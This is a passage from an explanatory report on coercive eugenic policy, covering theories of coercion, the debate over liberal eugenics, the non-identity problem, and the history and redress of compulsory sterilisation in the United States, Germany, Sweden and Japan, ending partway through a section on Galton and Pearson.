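# Coercive Eugenic Policy: How Ethical Theories Would Justify or Reject It

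## What is coercive eugenic policy, and what would justify it?

Eugenics is the attempt to change the inherited traits of a population by influencing who has children, or which children they have. A eugenic policy is coercive when the state pursues that change by force, threat or serious penalty. Governments in the United States, Scandinavia and Nazi Germany, among others, ran such policies in the twentieth century, most notoriously through compulsory sterilisation laws. Almost everyone now condemns those programmes, but people agree much less about why they were wrong. The reasons matter because someone who objects only to the bad science of the 1920s would have no objection to a coercive policy based on good science.

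### What the word covers

Francis Galton, an English scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 from a Greek term meaning "good in stock". His footnote, which Pearson reprints in *Life of Francis Galton*, describes a science of improving stock that covers not only the choice of mates but every influence that helps "the more suitable races or strains of blood" to prevail over the less suitable. In *Eugenics* (1904), a lecture to the Sociological Society in London, Galton said the practical aim was to get the "useful classes" to contribute more than their share to the next generation. He wanted to keep morals out of it as far as possible, arguing that all creatures would agree it is better to be healthy than sick. But his list of good qualities includes "manliness and courteous disposition", so his science already depended on a view about which people are valuable.

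Negative eugenics reduces births of people with unwanted traits, and positive eugenics increases births of people with wanted ones. Among the mildest forms of positive eugenics were the "Fitter Family" contests at American county fairs, where families competed for prizes much as livestock did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014). Plato's *Republic* describes a stricter form, a state-run scheme of mating meant to strengthen the guardian class. Galton gave different answers about which kind of eugenics should take priority. In a passage quoted in Paul's *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics* (2001), he called raising the productivity of the best stock far more important than repressing the worst. Yet in 1908, as Wilson notes in *Eugenics Undefended* (2019), he wrote that the "first object is to check the birth-rate of the Unfit". Compulsion has mostly been used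 for negative eugenics, and Paul points to a practical reason: encouraging people to have more children ordinarily requires their cooperation, while segregating or sterilising them does not.

Population control, unlike eugenics, aims to change the number of births, whatever the traits of the children. A law that limited every couple to one child would be population control. If it also allowed a second child to couples who passed an intelligence test, it would be eugenics as well. Encyclopedia.com's article *Eugenics* mentions a Chinese policy of the early 1990s that tried to stop couples with certain diseases from having children. That was selection by trait, even if it also lowered the birth rate.

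### From advice to force

State action on reproduction ranges from advice to force. In the mildest form, the state provides information through genetic counsellors, who explain test results to prospective parents and, as a matter of professional policy, leave the decision to them. The state goes further when it offers financial incentives. According to Paul, Galton proposed dowries for gifted young women and good houses at low rents for promising young couples. The state can also penalise choices it wants to discourage. In *Defending eugenics* (2018), the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly discusses a licence for parents, with fines for people who have children without one. The most extreme form is physical force, as when surgeons sterilised people without their consent under state laws.

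Coercion begins somewhere between payment and penalty, but exactly where is hard to say. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener distinguishes physical force from threats, which leave a person to act but make compliance the only way to avoid harm. A person who makes a threat proposes to make someone worse off for refusing, while a person who makes an offer proposes to make them better off for agreeing. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline for comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen.

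The same ambiguity arises in real cases. Some judges and states have proposed Norplant, a long-acting contraceptive implant, as a condition of probation or of continued welfare payments. A woman who already receives welfare stands to lose what she could normally expect, so the proposal is a threat. The probation case is harder to classify. If the usual sentence for a defendant's offence is prison, probation with an implant leaves her better off, but if she ought to have had probation anyway, the court is threatening to jail her unless she gives up her fertility for a time. Kiener also reports David Zimmerman's argument that an offer coerces when the person making it blocks a better alternative, and Joel Feinberg's that it coerces when refusal would bring an unacceptable consequence. On either account, the court probably coerces her.

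In ordinary use, coercion is not always wrong. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces, and he may be right to. This report uses the word in that sense, because defining coercion as wrongful by nature, as some philosophers do, would settle the ethics of coercive eugenics by stipulation. Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* argues that coercion matters socially and politically because of the kind of power one party holds over another, more than because of the pressure on a particular choice. This approach suits eugenic policy, since a state can enforce its will in ways that a disapproving neighbour cannot. It also avoids the odd conclusion that a fine does not coerce a couple who pay it and have the child anyway, which follows from some theorists' view that coercion has to succeed.

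Writers disagree about whether social pressure is coercive. Galton had great faith in its power, telling an audience in 1904 that very few "unsuitable marriages" would take place if society banned them. John Stuart Mill, who feared the "tyranny of custom", thought that public opinion could take away freedom as surely as law. Rodríguez López disagrees in *Liberal eugenics, coercion and social pressure* (2024). She imagines a mother who opposes vaccination but has her son vaccinated because a private school requires it. Rodríguez López argues that the school has changed the mother's options, but the mother still acts on her own preference among them. She does consider state pressure coercive, even when it is indirect. If a public health service refused to treat children whose genetic diseases their parents could have avoided, poor parents would have only a formal freedom to choose.

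This argument has a gap, because a man who hands his wallet to a robber also picks the option he likes best among those left to him. Choosing by one's own preferences is therefore not enough to make a choice free. The argument also needs social penalties to be mild, so that a parent still has real alternatives even if a child misses some birthday parties and people mutter about a bad mother. That seems right for vaccines, but it would be less plausible in a small community where everyone a couple depended on would shun them. The severity of the penalty looks like a better test of coercion than who imposes it. Still, a state that governs a prejudiced society runs a coercive eugenic policy only if its officials attach the penalty themselves or arrange for others to do so.

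### Liberal eugenics and the quarrel over the name

Most of today's defenders of genetic selection want the state to stay out of the decision. Liberal eugenics, a term that Nicholas Agar introduced in 1998, is the view that parents may use genetic technology to choose their children's traits. They choose by their own values and for the good of the child or the family, while the state stays neutral on which traits make for a good life. Most versions include some limits, such as a ban on choices that clearly harm the child. Some supporters think that parents have a duty to select, which Julian Savulescu calls procreative beneficence, but this is a moral duty, not a legal one. The voluntary version is not entirely new. Rodríguez López points out that many early eugenicists, including Galton, rejected almost any role for the state.

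Scholars dispute whether any of this should be called eugenics. Anomaly's essay defined eugenics broadly, as any effort to use reproduction so that the people who are born have qualities that help them thrive. Wilson, who had worked with survivors of the sterilisation programme in the Canadian province of Alberta, replied that this was like defining utilitarianism as the view that we should make people happy. He objected that most of eugenic history consisted of sorting people into those with good and bad traits and stopping the second group from having children. In his view, the aim was to improve the population, and individual thriving was at most a side benefit. He also complained that Anomaly had ignored most of the scholarship on that history, and he thought a publishable defence had to engage with it.

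Anomaly then joined Veit, Agar, Peter Singer and two others in a response, *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* (2021). They observe that most pregnant women in the West test for disorders such as Down syndrome, that many countries forbid cousin marriage, and that health services counsel groups at risk of Tay-Sachs disease. They argue that all of these practices are plainly eugenic, and that anyone who finds prenatal testing justifiable is a eugenicist. Borrowing a distinction from Agar, they say that slavery is wrong in every instance, whereas eugenics includes both good and bad practices, so the label should make people careful but cannot replace an argument.

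Wilson seems to be right about the definition. A couple who test a foetus for Tay-Sachs want a healthy child and usually aren't trying to change the gene pool, whereas a government that sets up a screening programme to make the disease rarer is. But Veit and colleagues are right that calling a practice eugenic doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Cavaliere's *Looking into the shadow* (2018) shows how much of the debate depends on the
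label. One side argues that modern practices share the features that made eugenics wrong, and the other that they lack them, but both often fail to establish what those features were. If eugenics is defined neutrally, both sides at least have to address that question openly.

### Five premises

Suppose a government proposes to stop people with some trait from having children, or to compel people with another trait to have more. To justify the compulsion, it needs five claims:

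1. Inheritance: parents pass the trait to their children through their genes.
2. Value: it would be better if fewer people, or more people, had the trait.
3. Effect: the policy would bring that change about.
4. Necessity: milder means, such as information or payment, would not.
5. Permission: the state may treat people in this way to get the result.

Genetics and the other sciences bear on inheritance, effect and necessity, but they cannot settle value or permission, which are moral questions. The case fails if any one of the five claims is false, so a critic does not always need a moral theory to defeat it. Many eugenicists took poverty, vagrancy and prostitution for inherited traits, and showing that they were mistaken is enough to defeat a plan to breed poverty out. Necessity is also hard to establish. Anomaly himself accepts that a state with good reason to coerce should restrict liberty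 as little as it can. He first recommends free contraception and genetic counselling, and he concedes that legal mandates are often more dangerous and less effective than voluntary choice.

### Better for whom?

Compulsory selection changes which children are born, without curing any child who would otherwise have been sick. This is a difficulty for the claim about value, because a government might defend the policy by saying that it spares children a life of illness.

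The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts a case in which the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a condition in women that doctors cannot treat but that always disappears within two months. If a woman who has it conceives now, she will have Anna, who will have a serious impairment but a life well worth living. If she waits two months, a different egg and sperm will meet, and she will have Ben, who will be healthy. Most people think that she should wait. Yet conceiving now would not make Anna worse off, because Anna would otherwise never exist, and it would not harm Ben, because he would never exist. If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for somebody, she would do nothing wrong by conceiving now. This is the non-identity problem. Many courts have faced it when an impaired child sues doctors who failed to warn the parents, and most deny the claim because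 the child would not exist without the mistake.

One response is to compare whole outcomes instead of asking who is better off. Suppose ten other people have a well-being of 80 each, Anna has 60, Ben has 90, and neither birth changes anyone else's life.

| Outcome | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is born | 890 | 80.9 |
| Anna is born | 860 | 78.2 |
| No child | 800 | 80.0 |

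Total and average well-being are both highest if Ben is born, so the total and average views both give the woman a reason to wait. The two views disagree about sterilisation, which prevents Anna's birth without Ben being born instead. This lowers total well-being by 60 units but slightly raises the average. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist anyway count, so Anna's absence counts neither for nor against sterilisation, and only the operation's effect on the woman matters.

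Each of these views has implications that are hard to accept. On the total view, a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members flourish, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the average view, it would be wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else were happier still. David Boonin keeps the person-affecting view and accepts that the woman who conceives Anna does no wrong, which many philosophers find hard to believe. Others try to show that she wrongs Anna without leaving her worse off, or find the fault in the woman's motives. Whichever of them is right, a government cannot claim to prevent children from being born for their own benefit unless their lives would be worse than no life at all. It has to appeal to the interests of other people or to the value of the outcome as a whole.

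### Comparing the theories

Since the case for compulsion needs all five claims, one can compare moral theories by asking which claims their defenders would reject.

Utilitarians hold that the right policy produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. They have no separate objection to the state using people in this way, so their verdict depends on the facts, on how they value populations, and on the suffering compulsion causes.

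Defenders of individual rights hold that each person has claims, such as those over their own body, that the state must respect even when violating them would bring better results. They can accept all the premises about inheritance, value, effect and necessity and still deny that the policy is permissible.

Defenders of fairness theories, the best known of which is John Rawls's, ask what terms people would accept if they did not know their own talents or place in society. They question who chooses the targeted trait and who bears the burden, because someone who might turn out to be "unfit" has reason to reject the policy.

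Virtue theorists ask what a person of good character would do and what a good human life consists of. Some could accept the claim about value because they admire human excellence, while others would see arrogance or contempt in any official who acted on it.

Many actual eugenicists relied on none of these. They ranked the race or the state above the person, and they used "better" to mean better for the nation or the stock.

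This way of sorting the theories casts doubt on one of Anomaly's claims. He argues that nearly all moral theories let a state require a procedure if the burden on the person is trivial compared with the social benefit, and he infers that the post-war rejection of eugenics was largely about facts. But losing the ability to have children is not a trivial burden, and a defender of rights would object even if all the facts supported the policy. Philosophers who condemn the old programmes also disagree about what made them wrong. *The problem with reproductive freedom*, an article on the ethics of assisted reproduction, contrasts Agar, who accepts the aim of genetic improvement but rejects coercion, with Michael Sandel, who thinks the drive to perfection is misguided whatever the means. Allen Buchanan and his co-authors object that the programmes distributed burdens and benefits unfairly.

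All four theories are about what is right, while metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are. It covers whether a judgement such as "Forced sterilisation is wrong" states a fact and, if so, what makes it true. Subjectivists think its truth depends on the attitudes of those who make it. Both subjectivists and people who believe in objective moral facts can be utilitarians or defenders of rights, so two people may agree entirely about metaethics and still disagree about whether the state may sterilise anyone.

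## What did the compulsory sterilisation programmes do, and on what grounds?

Most of the governments that ordered compulsory sterilisation in the twentieth century were democracies. More than thirty American states passed laws for it, starting with Indiana in 1907, and elected governments in Sweden and Japan ran programmes for decades after the Second World War. Nazi Germany ran the largest programme by far. Defenders of these laws rarely argued for all five claims that a case for compulsion needs. They said a lot about inheritance and the cost of institutions, but much less about whether sterilisation would make the unwanted traits rarer, or why the state had the right to order it.

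| Country | Years | Who approved the operation | People sterilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the 1970s | Mostly heads or boards of state institutions | 60,000 to 70,000 |
| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | Hereditary health courts | About 400,000 |
| Sweden | 1935 to 1975 | Mostly the National Board of Health | About 63,000, perhaps 27,000 of them under force or pressure |
| Japan | 1948 to 1996 | Regional review boards, where the patient had not consented | About 25,000, some 16,500 of them without consent |

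### The United States

Harry Sharp, a doctor at the Indiana State Reformatory, was sterilising inmates before any law allowed it. By his own account, he operated on about 500 of them between 1899 and 1909. He and the reformatory's superintendent lobbied for a statute, and the governor signed one in March 1907, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law* (2007). The statute required every state institution that held "confirmed criminals, idiots, rapists, and imbeciles" to appoint two surgeons. The Indiana General Assembly justified the act in its preamble on the ground that heredity played "a most important part" in transmitting crime, idiocy and imbecility.

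The evidence for that was poor. One influential source in Indiana was an 1881 study of poor families around Indianapolis by a preacher, Oscar McCulloch, who called them the Tribe of Ishmael. McCulloch claimed that one man had low cunning and had seduced all his own daughters. A local charity's case history described the same man as sober and very industrious, and his employer and his minister agreed.

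A new governor stopped the operations in 1909, and in 1921 the state's supreme court struck the law down because it denied inmates due process. The legislature passed another law in 1927 that let inmates appeal to the courts. Institutions kept their records in different ways, so the total is uncertain. The Indiana Historical Bureau puts it at about 2,500, including the 500 operations that Sharp claimed. Many of the patients were children. A state psychiatrist counted 141 people sterilised under a 1931 law by May 1934, and 88 of them were between six and fifteen years old.

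Thirty-two US states had sterilisation laws at some point. Historians often give a national total of about 60,000 people sterilised, while the Teaching American History website's introduction to *Buck v. Bell* puts the figure at almost 70,000. Much of the gap may come from which years are counted. The legal historian Paul Lombardo cites a count of nearly 60,000 for 1927 to 1964 alone, and surgeons had sterilised another 8,515 people by 1927.

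California carried out about 20,000 of these operations, a third of the total on the lower estimate. Its 1909 law let the medical superintendents of state homes and hospitals sterilise patients whom they classed as "feebleminded", a loose label for low intelligence, or whose conditions they thought hereditary. The law did not mention race, but *Disproportionate Sterilization of Latinos Under California's Eugenic Sterilization Program, 1920–1945* (Novak, Lira and colleagues, 2018) found that officials recommended Latino men for the operation at a rate 23 per cent higher than other men, and Latina women at a rate 59 per cent higher than other women. The study used 17,362 recommendation forms and census counts of each institution's residents, identified Latino patients by Spanish surname, and adjusted for age and period.

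The forms record recommendations, so some of these patients may never have had the operation. But the study compares only people already in institutions, so it cannot measure any bias in who was sent there. *Mexican Americans and Eugenic Sterilization* (Lira and Stern, 2014) reports that officials justified the operations by describing patients of Mexican origin as mentally defective and too fertile. The complaint about fertility shows that officials were worried about how many children Mexican Americans had, as well as about disease.

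Virginia's programme mainly targeted poor white people. Albert Priddy, who ran the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, counted prostitutes and "non-producing and shiftless persons" living on charity among those who should not reproduce, according to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *Buck v. Bell*. He told a court that families wanted domestic servants so badly that he could have placed half of his young women of average intelligence, but they kept coming back pregnant. A sterilised woman could go out to work, and the state no longer had to pay for her keep.

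### Buck v. Bell

Virginia passed its sterilisation law in March 1924. Aubrey Strode, the lawyer who drafted it, knew that judges had struck down earlier laws for lack of safeguards, so he gave patients notice, a guardian, a hearing and a right of appeal. Priddy then chose an eighteen-year-old patient, Carrie Buck, for a test case. Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a boyhood friend of Strode's and a former director of the Colony who had approved Priddy's requests to sterilise patients. Lombardo went through Strode's private papers and the Colony's minutes for *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (1985), and found that Whitehead called no witnesses for Buck and reported on the case to the Colony's own board. In December 1925 Whitehead and Strode told the board that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead lost the case deliberately.

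In *Buck v. Bell (May 2, 1927)*, the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes first considered the procedure and found that it protected the patient's rights very carefully. In practice the safeguards were weak. The guardian the Colony's board used for Carrie Buck later represented as many as twenty-five patients at once, and he accepted less than the legal fee because there was so little work to do.

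The legislature had declared that heredity was important in insanity and imbecility, and the trial court had found that Carrie Buck would probably have "socially inadequate offspring". Holmes wrote that the Supreme Court could not say, as a matter of law, that these grounds did not exist, and that if they existed they justified the operation. No one had properly contested the claim about inheritance before it reached the Court.

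Holmes's best-known argument in the opinion was that the state may call on its best citizens to give their lives for the public welfare, so it would be strange if it could not ask a lesser sacrifice of "those who already sap the strength of the State". He was comparing a soldier's death with the loss of fertility.

The argument works only if the public danger is serious enough to compare with war. Holmes wrote of the country "being swamped with incompetence", but he gave no evidence that this was happening. He also said that the people concerned often did not feel the operation as a sacrifice. That may have been true of some patients because they did not know what it had done to them. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, Priddy's Colony sterilised twenty women in 1916, before the law explicitly allowed it, and staff did not immediately tell some of them that they could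 no longer have children. Conscription also differs from sterilisation because an army conscripts people for what they can do, whereas Holmes treated a person's supposed uselessness as a reason to put the burden on her.

Holmes also cited a legal precedent, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, in which the Court had upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. He wrote that the principle behind vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Harry Laughlin, a eugenicist who wrote a model sterilisation law for the states, had proposed the comparison in 1922, and Strode had taken it up. The argument is that the state may interfere with one person's body to protect other people's health, and that a hereditary defect threatens their health. The penalty for refusing vaccination in *Jacobson* was a five-dollar fine. Whitehead did not object that vaccination was nothing like "permanent bodily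 mutilation" until he petitioned for a rehearing, after the decision had caused an outcry. The Court rejected the petition.

The last objection was about equality, since the law applied only to people in state institutions. Holmes called this the "usual last resort of constitutional arguments". He answered that a legislature may start with the cases it can reach, and that releasing sterilised patients would make room for others. On this view, people would pass through the asylum in order to be sterilised. Because the law covered only those in institutions, a person's risk also depended heavily on whether relatives or officials had committed her, which happened far more often to the poor.

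Holmes wrote of the Buck family, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." None of the three was an imbecile, even by the standards of the time. The Colony's own doctors had assessed Carrie Buck's mental age as nine and her mother Emma's as nearly eight, which put both in the milder category of "moron". Carrie's school records cast doubt even on that. She had reached the sixth grade in five years, and a teacher had described her conduct and lessons as very good. The main evidence of her immorality was that she had a child outside marriage. By her own account, a nephew of her foster parents had raped her, and Lombardo argues that the family had her committed to save its reputation.

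The evidence against her daughter Vivian was even weaker. A social worker testified that the baby, then about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". A eugenics researcher had tested Vivian by having her foster mother pass a coin in front of her face, and she did not follow it with her eyes. Vivian later made the honour roll at school, before dying of an infectious disease at eight.

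These discoveries show that the state had no case against Carrie Buck under its own law, but they don't refute Holmes's moral argument that the operation is justified if the grounds exist. Someone who accepts that argument could say that Virginia's only mistake was choosing the wrong woman. Lombardo warns readers not to take his findings as approval of sterilising people whom the law might have described accurately.

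Of the five premises, Virginia's lawyers argued hardest for inheritance, using four expert witnesses. They also argued for necessity, claiming that the only alternative was to confine women at public expense through their childbearing years. Holmes supplied the argument for permission. Nobody in the case showed that sterilising inmates would noticeably reduce feeblemindedness in Virginia. Phrases such as "socially inadequate" hid the claim about value by making poverty and sexual behaviour sound like medical conditions.

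Surgeons sterilised almost 28,000 Americans in the ten years after *Buck v. Bell*, more than three times as many as in the previous twenty years. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court ruled out sterilisation as a punishment, but it has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*. Virginia sterilised about 8,300 people before its programme ended in 1972, and North Carolina's programme ran until 1977.

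### Germany

Hitler's cabinet passed its sterilisation law on 14 July 1933, less than six months after he took office, and it came into force in January 1934. Parts of it closely resembled Virginia's law because both drew on Laughlin's model. The *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933) listed eight conditions, including "congenital mental deficiency", schizophrenia, epilepsy, blindness and deafness, and also covered chronic alcoholism. A state doctor or the head of an institution could apply to have someone sterilised. A special court, made up of a presiding judge and two doctors, decided the case. If the court ordered the operation, the police could use force to carry out the order.

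These hereditary health courts were rarely an effective safeguard. According to figures from the historian Henry Friedlander, reproduced by the University of Oregon, doctors, institutions and others reported 388,400 people in 1934 and 1935. About two-thirds of those reports led to a hearing, and almost every hearing ended in an order to sterilise. "Congenital feeblemindedness" accounted for more than half of the orders, followed by schizophrenia at about a quarter and epilepsy at 14 per cent. According to Bachrach (2004), the courts relied partly on family trees and on intelligence tests with questions that depended on schooling.

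Most historians now put the number of people sterilised under the Nazi programme at about 400,000. Gisela Bock, in a major 1986 study, counted about 360,000 within Germany's 1937 borders and 40,000 outside them. Friedlander's figures come to about 375,000. Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors*, gives an older range of 200,000 to 350,000, and Lombardo's 1985 article speaks of "millions", which later research does not support.

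The number of deaths is much less certain. *Coercive Sterilization in Nazi Germany*, Nowak's review of Bock's book, reports that officials admitted a death rate of 0.5 per cent for women and 0.1 per cent for men, or about 1,100 deaths if half of Bock's 360,000 were women. The review gives the true rate as 5 per cent, or about 18,000 deaths. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum says only that hundreds of women died. The sources agree that most of the dead were women, for whom the operation was more invasive.

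Genetics does not easily explain the choice of conditions. Haemophilia is definitely hereditary, yet it was not a ground for sterilisation. Prostitution was not a ground either, but courts could have prostitutes sterilised by diagnosing them as feebleminded. Nowak concludes that doctors often turned a judgement about someone's work, family and social position into a prediction about their genes.

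Many patients signed their own applications, but their signatures were weak evidence that they wanted to be sterilised. In Hamburg 80 per cent of applications were officially voluntary. Psychiatric hospitals could refuse to release people who had not had the operation, and some Protestant institutions urged patients to apply as a sacrifice for the community. Bock found that such applications were very rarely made freely.

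Defenders of the German law used scientific language to argue that the conditions it targeted were inherited, and financial terms to argue that preventing them was worthwhile. A 1936 propaganda slide, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum reproduces, claimed that the 5.50 Reichsmarks spent each day on one hereditarily ill person would support a healthy family. The law's defenders made less effort to show that compulsion was necessary. Prussian health officials had proposed a voluntary sterilisation law in 1932, but the Nazi regime did not wait to see whether such a law would be enough. Supporters of racial hygiene, the German form of eugenics, considered compulsion permissible because they assumed that the nation's claims came before the individual's.

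Bock believed that a German parliament would have rejected the sterilisation law. Nowak is less sure, because eugenic ideas had support across most of the political spectrum, and he thinks only the Catholic Centre Party would certainly have voted against it. Catholics did resist more than others. In Münster, 70 per cent of those sterilised in 1934 had formally objected, compared with 15 per cent nationally.

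Courts in Nazi Germany ordered sterilisations from 1934, and the organised killing of disabled people began in 1939, when the regime also cut back the sterilisation programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reverses this order, describing the killing of people in institutions as an early policy and forced sterilisation as a later one. Doctors and officials murdered an estimated 300,000 people with disabilities and mental illnesses, according to a 2024 Bundestag committee report. The order matters for the moral argument because people sometimes condemn sterilisation mainly as a step towards murder. Bock called sterilisation an injustice of its own kind, and it would have been one even if no killing had followed.

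### Sweden

Sweden's first sterilisation law took effect in 1935, under a Social Democratic government that was building the country's welfare state. It covered people with mental illness or an intellectual disability who could not give valid consent. Officials could approve the operation if the person was likely to pass the condition on or would be unable to bring up children. In 1941 parliament extended the law to people with a serious physical disease or an "asocial way of life".

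Sweden's 1941 law required consent from anyone able to give it. But officials could make sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion, and a woman who signed for either reason had not chosen freely, so the victims are hard to count. Surgeons performed about 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, more than 90% of them on women. In 2000, a government commission estimated that about 21,000 people had been sterilised by force and another 6,000 under pressure, with about 4,000 cases unclear. Many of the others were mothers who wanted no more children. The number of operations peaked in the late 1940s, when the Nazi programme was already public knowledge.

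Swedish reformers relied less on inheritance than the Americans did. Alva and Gunnar Myrdal, whose 1934 book on the falling birth rate shaped Swedish family policy, wanted the state to help parents with housing and child care and to stop some people from becoming parents. If the reason for sterilising someone is that they cannot look after a child, it makes no difference whether their disability is genetic. But sterilisation is then harder to justify as necessary, because a welfare state can help struggling parents or find other homes for their children. Lawmakers mostly assumed permission for people who could not consent, as though being unable to agree to an operation meant having no right to refuse it.

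Historians had written about Sweden's sterilisation programme before a Swedish newspaper series in 1997 made it an international scandal. Wilson's bibliography *Eugenics and Philosophy* (2017) notes that these revelations about Sweden and its neighbours received widespread attention. People were shocked partly because they admired the government responsible.

### Japan

Japan's parliament passed the Eugenic Protection Law unanimously in 1948, under a new democratic constitution. The country was short of food and housing, and millions of soldiers and settlers had returned from its lost empire. The law made abortion widely available. Its first article stated that it aimed to protect mothers' health and to prevent the birth of "inferior" descendants.

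If a doctor decided that a patient had one of the listed hereditary conditions and that sterilisation was in the public interest, he had to apply to a regional review board, which could approve the operation without the patient's consent. In 1952 parliament also allowed the sterilisation of people whose mental illness or intellectual disability was not hereditary, if a guardian agreed. Government guidance allowed doctors to restrain, anaesthetise or deceive patients who resisted.

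By the official count, surgeons in Japan sterilised about 25,000 people because of disability or disease, about 16,500 of them without consent. Most were women. A 2023 parliamentary report found that the youngest were nine years old and that staff had told some patients they were having a different operation. Consent is doubtful even in the cases counted as voluntary, which include people with leprosy, an infectious disease, whom sanatoria commonly expected to be sterilised before they could marry.

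The Japanese law stated the claim about value as its purpose without defending it. Its sponsors argued that the law was necessary because they feared that capable couples would use birth control while others did not, lowering the quality of the population unless the state stepped in. To show that the state was permitted to compel sterilisation, they relied on the words "public interest", which officials advised were enough to make compulsion constitutional. In practice the law did not keep to the inheritance premise, since it came to cover people whose conditions their children could not inherit. The eugenic clauses stayed in force until 1996, when parliament removed them and renamed the law.

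### Britain's rejected bill

Britain, where Galton had founded the movement, never passed a sterilisation law. In July 1931 a Labour MP, Archibald Church, asked the House of Commons for leave to bring in a bill for the voluntary sterilisation of mental patients. He said openly that it was a first step and that a compulsory law might follow. The House refused by 167 votes to 89. In 1934 a government committee also recommended voluntary sterilisation.

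Catholics opposed sterilisation on principle, and many in the labour movement suspected that it would target the poor. The science was also in doubt. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who accepted sterilisation in some cases, wrote in 1929 that too little was known to justify a wider law. In a passage that Encyclopedia Virginia quotes, he warned that it was dangerous for a community to let its "moral reprobations" pass for science, as he thought some American states had done.

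British policy also involved coercion. An act of 1913 let authorities confine people they classed as mentally defective, partly to stop them having children. Still, the British vote shows that politicians of the time could hear the eugenic case and reject it, so the ideas of the age alone do not explain what other countries did.

### Redress

Survivors mostly waited decades for any official response. In the United States, Virginia settled a lawsuit brought on behalf of people sterilised at Priddy's former Colony by agreeing to try to find them, explain what the operation had done and offer counselling and medical treatment. The state's governor apologised in 2002. North Carolina passed a compensation law in 2013, followed by Virginia in 2015 and California in 2021. In Canada, Leilani Muir won a case against Alberta in 1996 for wrongful confinement and sterilisation, and more than 900 other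 legal actions followed. Sweden began paying 175,000 kronor to each successful claimant in 1999.

After 1945, many people in Germany regarded the 1933 law as scientifically defensible and not as a typical Nazi injustice. This left its victims in a weaker position than others the regime had persecuted. Politik & Kultur's *Den Opfern ihre Geschichte zurückgeben* reports that the Bundestag did not expressly recognise them as victims of Nazi persecution until the end of January 2025, when it passed a motion unanimously.

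Japan's government argued for years that the operations had been legal at the time. In 2019 parliament offered survivors 3.2 million yen each, but only about 1,100 people had qualified by the middle of 2024. Survivors had meanwhile sued, and the state relied on a rule that bars claims for damages after twenty years. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the sterilisation clauses had been unconstitutional from the start, because they violated the right not to suffer bodily intrusion against one's will and the right to equal treatment. It also refused to let the state use the time limit, saying that doing so would be gravely unjust.

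Parliament passed a new compensation law that October. It grants 15 million yen, roughly 100,000 dollars, to each person sterilised and 5 million yen to spouses, and relatives can claim if the victim has died. People who had abortions under the eugenic clauses can receive 2 million yen. The law took effect in January 2025 and gives claimants five years to apply. Finding eligible people is difficult because many records are gone and some survivors never learned that they had been sterilised.

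## Which doctrines put the race or the state above the individual?

The officials who ordered sterilisations mostly assumed that the state was entitled to do so. Some writers tried to justify this assumption by denying that morality is chiefly about individuals. They held that a nation or a race has a value of its own, and that people's claims depend on what they contribute to it. This doctrine supports compulsory eugenics more directly than any other moral theory, because on this view it takes little further argument to conclude that the state may eliminate a trait that weakens the nation.

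### Galton's civic religion

Galton began his 1904 lecture with a fable in which a wise sparrow or rat goes round a zoo at night, asking the animals for their opinions to build a system of absolute morality. It fails because predators and prey want different things and the cuckoo objects to maternal affection. Galton concluded that good character is relative to the current form of civilisation, so he wanted to keep morals out of eugenics. He thought eugenics should aim only to have each class or sect represented by its best specimens, who would then work out their common civilisation "in their own way". Artists would value artistic talent, for example, and mystics would value religious absorption.

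This is more tolerant than most later eugenics, but by the end of the lecture Galton is less tolerant and judges people by their usefulness to the state. He wanted researchers to classify the population by "civic usefulness", and he trusted the community to refuse representatives of criminals and of others it rated undesirable. He expected largely national gains. If the average Briton rose to the level of the better half, he said, politics would become more provident and the country would be fitter for its "vast imperial opportunities".

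Galton also argued that eugenics was a duty. He claimed that nature improves a species slowly and ruthlessly, that people could do the same work quickly and kindly, and that they ought to do it because they can. But being able to produce a result makes it a duty only if the result is worth producing, and nature's tendency towards that result does not show that it is.

Galton hoped that eugenics would enter the national conscience "like a new religion". In a paper the following year, he argued that people all over the world obey without resentment the strict marriage taboos set by religion and custom, so a non-eugenic marriage might one day cause as much loathing as a marriage between brother and sister. He therefore expected eugenics to need little force, but his ethics did little to limit the force it could use. In a 1907 lecture at Oxford, he discussed how reliable a forecast about the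 children of "degenerate" parents had to be to justify drastic measures. He considered the maxim that many guilty people should escape rather than one innocent person suffer. He replied that natural selection does not follow that sentiment and that it is "dangerous to yield far to it".

### Pearson's nation as an organism

Karl Pearson, the statistician who became Galton's closest ally, gave the nation a larger role. Speaking in Newcastle in November 1900, after a series of British defeats in the Boer War, he described a nation as an organised whole in constant struggle with its rivals, through trade as well as war. To survive, he argued, it needed able citizens who felt they belonged together.

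Pearson concluded from this that the state should reduce hardship and class conflict, because a country cannot be strong if many of its people are hungry and untrained. He also wanted the state to keep the weaker stocks from multiplying as fast as the better ones. He claimed that a quarter of married people produced half of the next generation, so it mattered a great deal which quarter. He thought the nation should foster exceptional people, but for national purposes, as breeders raise prize cattle to improve the herd.

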